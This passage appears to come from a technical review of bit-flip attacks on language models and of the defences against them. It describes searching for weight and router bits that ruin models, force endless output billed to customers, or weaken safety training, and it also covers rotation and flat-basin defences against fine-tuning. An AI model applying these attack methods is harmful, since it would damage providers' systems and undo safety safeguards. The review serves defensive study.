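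*TFL* describes the side effects as minor but gives no accuracies for the undamaged models. Xu and colleagues had measured the same three models in 8 bits, which allows a rough comparison. DROP tests reading comprehension and TriviaQA tests factual knowledge.

| Model | DROP, undamaged | After *TFL* | GSM8K, undamaged | After *TFL* | TriviaQA, undamaged | After *TFL* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
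| Qwen3-8B | 68% | 76% | 76% | 81% | 71% | 48% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 49% | 56% | 66% | 65% | 75% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65% | 62% | 83% | 65% | 75% | 52% |

The two teams must have tested somewhat differently, since two of the models appear to have improved at reading comprehension after the attack. But all three scored at least 22 points lower on TriviaQA, which suggests that the flips damaged factual recall well beyond the two chosen questions.

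Protecting the output layer makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it. With that layer protected, the attack on the 8-bit Qwen3-8B needed 17 bit flips instead of four. Guo and colleagues note that bit flips can also weaken a model's safety training.

### Answers that do not stop

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. In *Groundhog Bit-Flip Attack*, Huakang Lin and colleagues found that some experts are active mainly when the model is about to produce the marker that ends its answer. If bit flips in the router stop it from choosing those experts, the model may keep writing until it reaches its output limit, and customers who pay by the token are charged for the extra text.

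Lin and colleagues find these experts by comparing how often each one is active at the end marker and at other tokens. An expert active at 80% of endings and 10% of other tokens would score 0.7. They then flip three router bits for each expert they want to silence. The search for these bits takes little compute because it recalculates only the router's choices, using activations saved from a single run of the model.

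The table shows the results of silencing experts throughout the model on the task of sorting news articles into four topics. Answers were limited to 1,024 tokens.

| Model | Flips | Average increase in length | Accuracy before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral-8x7B | 111 | 2,510% | 83.8% | 80.0% |
| Phi-3.5-MoE | 48 | 131% | 85.6% | 75.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 75 | 556% | 80.0% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 120 | 46,400% | 81.0% | 16.0% |

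The percentages are large partly because a normal answer to this task is only a few tokens long. DeepSeek-V2-Lite had the largest increase, but the flips also ruined the model. Mixtral and GPT-OSS are more worrying because they still gave the right answer almost as often as before. The extra text may be easy to notice even in their output, since the models wrote repetitive loops when Lin and colleagues switched off the same kind of experts directly. A provider can also limit the cost of each request by lowering the output limit.

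The paper's headline figure, an average increase of 5,912%, comes from switching experts off directly in software. Its results for coding agents and for models that reason before answering also come from direct switching. For GPT-OSS, the figures for bit flips and for direct switching are identical to the last digit. A flip that makes a router bias very negative could have the same effect as switching the expert off, but the match could also be a copying error.

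### Attacks without the victim's weights

The attacks so far require a copy of the victim's weights. In *Invisible Hands*, Almalky, Wang and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who knows only the victim's architecture and has a public model with the same architecture and any public dataset. Without calculating gradients, their method runs the public model on the data and finds the layer that most changes the spread of the activations. It ranks that layer's weights by their size times the overall size of the activations they multiply. It then tests flips in the leading bits of the top weights and keeps those that harm the model. This steers the search towards the extreme channels that Liu and Chen describe.

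It took at most 16 bit flips to ruin text generation in the 8-bit models, and between 1 and 24 in the four 4-bit models tested. One flip in the 4-bit Llama-2-7B raised its perplexity from 13.8 to 665 and reduced its MMLU accuracy from 39.5% to 23.5%. Leaving out the gradients halves the memory the attacker needs for Llama-3-8B, from about 68 gigabytes to 34.

Almalky and colleagues chose which bits to flip using one dataset, and the flips did similar damage on the others. However, the tests appear to have attacked the same public models used in the search, with the same weights, so they don't establish that flipping the same bits would still work after a company has trained its own version.

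*Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs* (Wang, Larson and colleagues, 2026) tested a case in which the weights can differ. A vision-language model answers questions about images. Developers usually build one by connecting an image-reading network to an existing language model and training the combination. Wang and colleagues ran five search methods on three language models, picking 64 bits per method in each model. They then flipped the bits at the same positions, one at a time, in nine vision-language models built on those three.

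The methods included progressive bit search, the method from *Invisible Hands*, and AttentionBreaker, an evolutionary search designed for language models. The other two were versions of Galil and colleagues' sign-flip attack. The table shows how many of the 64 flips cut accuracy by at least half. "Vision" means the three vision-language models built on the model to its left.

| Search method | Llama-2-7B | Vision | Gemma-2-2B | Vision | Mistral-7B | Vision |
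|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionBreaker | 1 | 64 | 0 | 0 | 62 | 62–63 |
| Progressive bit search | 0 | 2 | 3 | 5–6 | 44 | 33–46 |
| *Invisible Hands* | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Sign flips, random input | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 9–12 |
| Sign flips, weights only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

So the same positions can halve the accuracy of a vision-language model, but how often they do depends heavily on the search method and the model. The jump from 1 to 64 in the first row probably comes from the difference between the tests. Llama-2-7B starts at 47.1% on four-option questions, where guessing gives 25%, so even a ruined model that guesses keeps more than half of its accuracy. The questions about images were open-ended, so a ruined model can score zero on them. Of those 64 flips, 61 had already raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B above 1,000.

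Many of the harmful flips would be easy to detect. In the vision-language models built on Llama-2-7B, at least 58 of the 64 AttentionBreaker flips made the model give the same output, often a blank, to more than half of the questions.

### Which attacks ran on real memory

Of these studies, only *TFL* describes flips in physical memory. Guo and colleagues used Rowhammer on an older desktop computer with two 4-gigabyte DDR3 modules and found about 5.5 million bits that would flip. They also tested a DDR4 module. They don't report the hardware success rate separately from the software results. Their largest model has 14 billion weights, which take up about 28 gigabytes in 16-bit form, so the DDR3 machine's 8 gigabytes of memory couldn't have held all of it.

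The other attacks changed the stored numbers in software. Lin and colleagues say they did not carry out their attack on hardware, and Wang and colleagues treat physical flips as out of scope. Large models usually run on data-centre GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, but the GPU attacks described earlier flipped bits only in GDDR6. Xu and colleagues had smaller devices in mind, which often have no ECC.

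### Spreading large activations by rotation

If extreme activations turn single flips into disasters, spreading them out should help. Liu and Chen do this without retraining the model. They multiply a layer's activations X by a rotation matrix Q, and multiply its weights W by the reverse rotation Qᵀ. A rotation followed by its reverse changes nothing, so

(XQ)(QᵀW) = XW

and the layer gives the same output, apart from small differences when the rotated weights are rounded to 8 bits.

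A layer with two activations, 6 and 0.1, and two weights, 0.5 and 0.3, outputs 6 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 3.03. The simplest version of the method replaces each pair of numbers with their sum and their difference, both divided by √2. The activations become 4.31 and 4.17, the weights become 0.57 and 0.14, and the output is still 3.03. If a flip now adds 1 to the first weight, the error is 4.31 instead of 6. The benefit grows with the number of channels. With 512 channels, an activation of 6 contributes only about 0.27 to each, and the same flip causes about a twenty-third of the original error.

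Mixing every channel with every other would slow the model down, so Liu and Chen rank the channels by their largest activation on sample text and mix the most extreme ones most widely.

Before rounding, the rotation does not flatten the loss basin. It turns the landscape without changing its shape, so the eigenvalues of the Hessian stay the same. But a bit flip changes only one weight, and after the rotation the steepest directions no longer line up with single weights. An attacker would have to change many weights together to follow a steep direction. Neither the trace nor the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian measures this protection.

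The table shows the results of 1,000 trials per model with random flips at the same 0.03% rate. A trial counts as a failure if the model's perplexity is above 100.

| Model | Failures, ordinary | Highest perplexity | Failures, rotated | Highest perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2 | 226 | 0 | 15.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 1 | 153 | 0 | 12.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 1 | 934 | 0 | 6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34 | 32,500 | 0 | 8.4 |

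For the first three models, the absence of failures is weak evidence, since the ordinary versions failed only once or twice. The much lower peaks in perplexity are better evidence. RADAR, the checksum defence that sets damaged groups of weights to zero, failed in every trial because there were so many flips that it erased far too much of the model.

Liu and Chen also ran progressive bit search on eight models, then repeated it on the rotated weights. The ordinary models passed a perplexity of 100 after 2 to 18 flips. Six of the rotated models stayed below that perplexity for all 100 flips in the test, and the other two passed it after 79 and 99 flips. After 100 flips, the rotated Qwen2.5-7B was still close to its normal accuracy on three question-answering tests.

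Most of this protection seems to come from rotation in general. QuaRot, an existing rotation method designed only to reduce rounding errors, did about equally well on five of the eight models. The new method did better on the three smallest and usually slows the model less. On an NVIDIA H200, it slowed prompt processing by 5% to 14% and the generation of each token by 0.5% to 10%, compared with 14% to 68% and 4% to 15% for QuaRot. The extra storage was below 0.6%.

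Liu and Chen also considered an attacker who knows the rotation and wants to recreate one of the original fatal flips. This would take 1,906 flips in OPT-125M and 12,197 in Llama-2-7B. They point out that an attack might need fewer, because a different set of flips could do as much harm. A harder test would use the search from *SBFA*, which ruined an 8-bit Llama 3 model with one flip, while progressive bit search needed three.

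The rotation covers only the large tables of 8-bit weights, not the embeddings, the scale factors or the normalisation weights, which multiply each channel by a different number and so don't fit the rotation. An adaptive attacker would target these unprotected numbers. In the 8-bit Gemma3-12B, Guo and colleagues found no fatal single flip among the 8-bit weights, but they found 22 when they could also change the 16-bit numbers, which the rotation doesn't protect.

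### Flat basins against fine-tuning

Researchers have also applied flat-basin training to language models, but mainly to resist fine-tuning, which is further training on new data. Fine-tuning can undo earlier training, including training that removed knowledge or taught the model to refuse harmful requests.

Unlearning is training that removes particular knowledge from a model. A little fine-tuning on related text can bring the knowledge back, and this is called a relearning attack. *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks* (Fan, Jia and colleagues, 2025) treats the attack as a weight perturbation and combines unlearning with SAM. SAM's uphill step would then point in the direction that most weakens the forgetting. The aim is to keep the knowledge hidden throughout a region around the final weights, so that fine-tuning must move the weights further to recover it.

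Fan and colleagues report that smoothing the loss made unlearning significantly more robust to relearning, and that SAM was particularly effective among the methods they tried. Smoothing also helped against jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's restrictions.

*Vaccine* (2024) addresses the case where a company lets customers fine-tune a model on their own data, which may contain harmful examples. Its method, perturbation-aware alignment, adds a harmful perturbation to each layer's activations, rather than to the weights, during safety training so that the model learns to behave well despite it. *Targeted Vaccine* (2024), a later variant, explains that each training step needs two forward and backward passes, the first to find the perturbation for every layer and the second to calculate the update with those perturbations in place. Storing them all takes a lot of GPU memory,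 so the paper examines whether perturbing only selected layers is enough.

The first paper reports that its models were significantly less harmful after fine-tuning on harmful data and lost little ordinary performance. Its stated limitations include the extra computation and a weak extension to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common form of safety training.

The conclusions of the unlearning paper and *Vaccine* concern fine-tuning and jailbreaks and don't mention bit flips. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to very many weights, which a flat basin can absorb more easily than a large change to one weight from a bit flip. Perturbing the activations is somewhat closer to a bit flip, since a flipped weight also shifts later activations, but a flip on an extreme channel may shift them much further than the training did.

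Flat-basin training could still help with bit flips indirectly. If curvature grows with the square of a weight's input, as in the OneFlip example, a weight with an input of 6 has 900 times the curvature of one with an input of 0.2. A penalty on the trace of the Hessian would therefore penalize the extreme channels most, and those are also where Liu and Chen found the fatal bits. It is unclear whether a language model could work without those channels, because extreme activations strongly influence its output. One could test this by training two small language models, one with the penalty and one without, then comparing their largest activations and running the search from *SBFA* on both.
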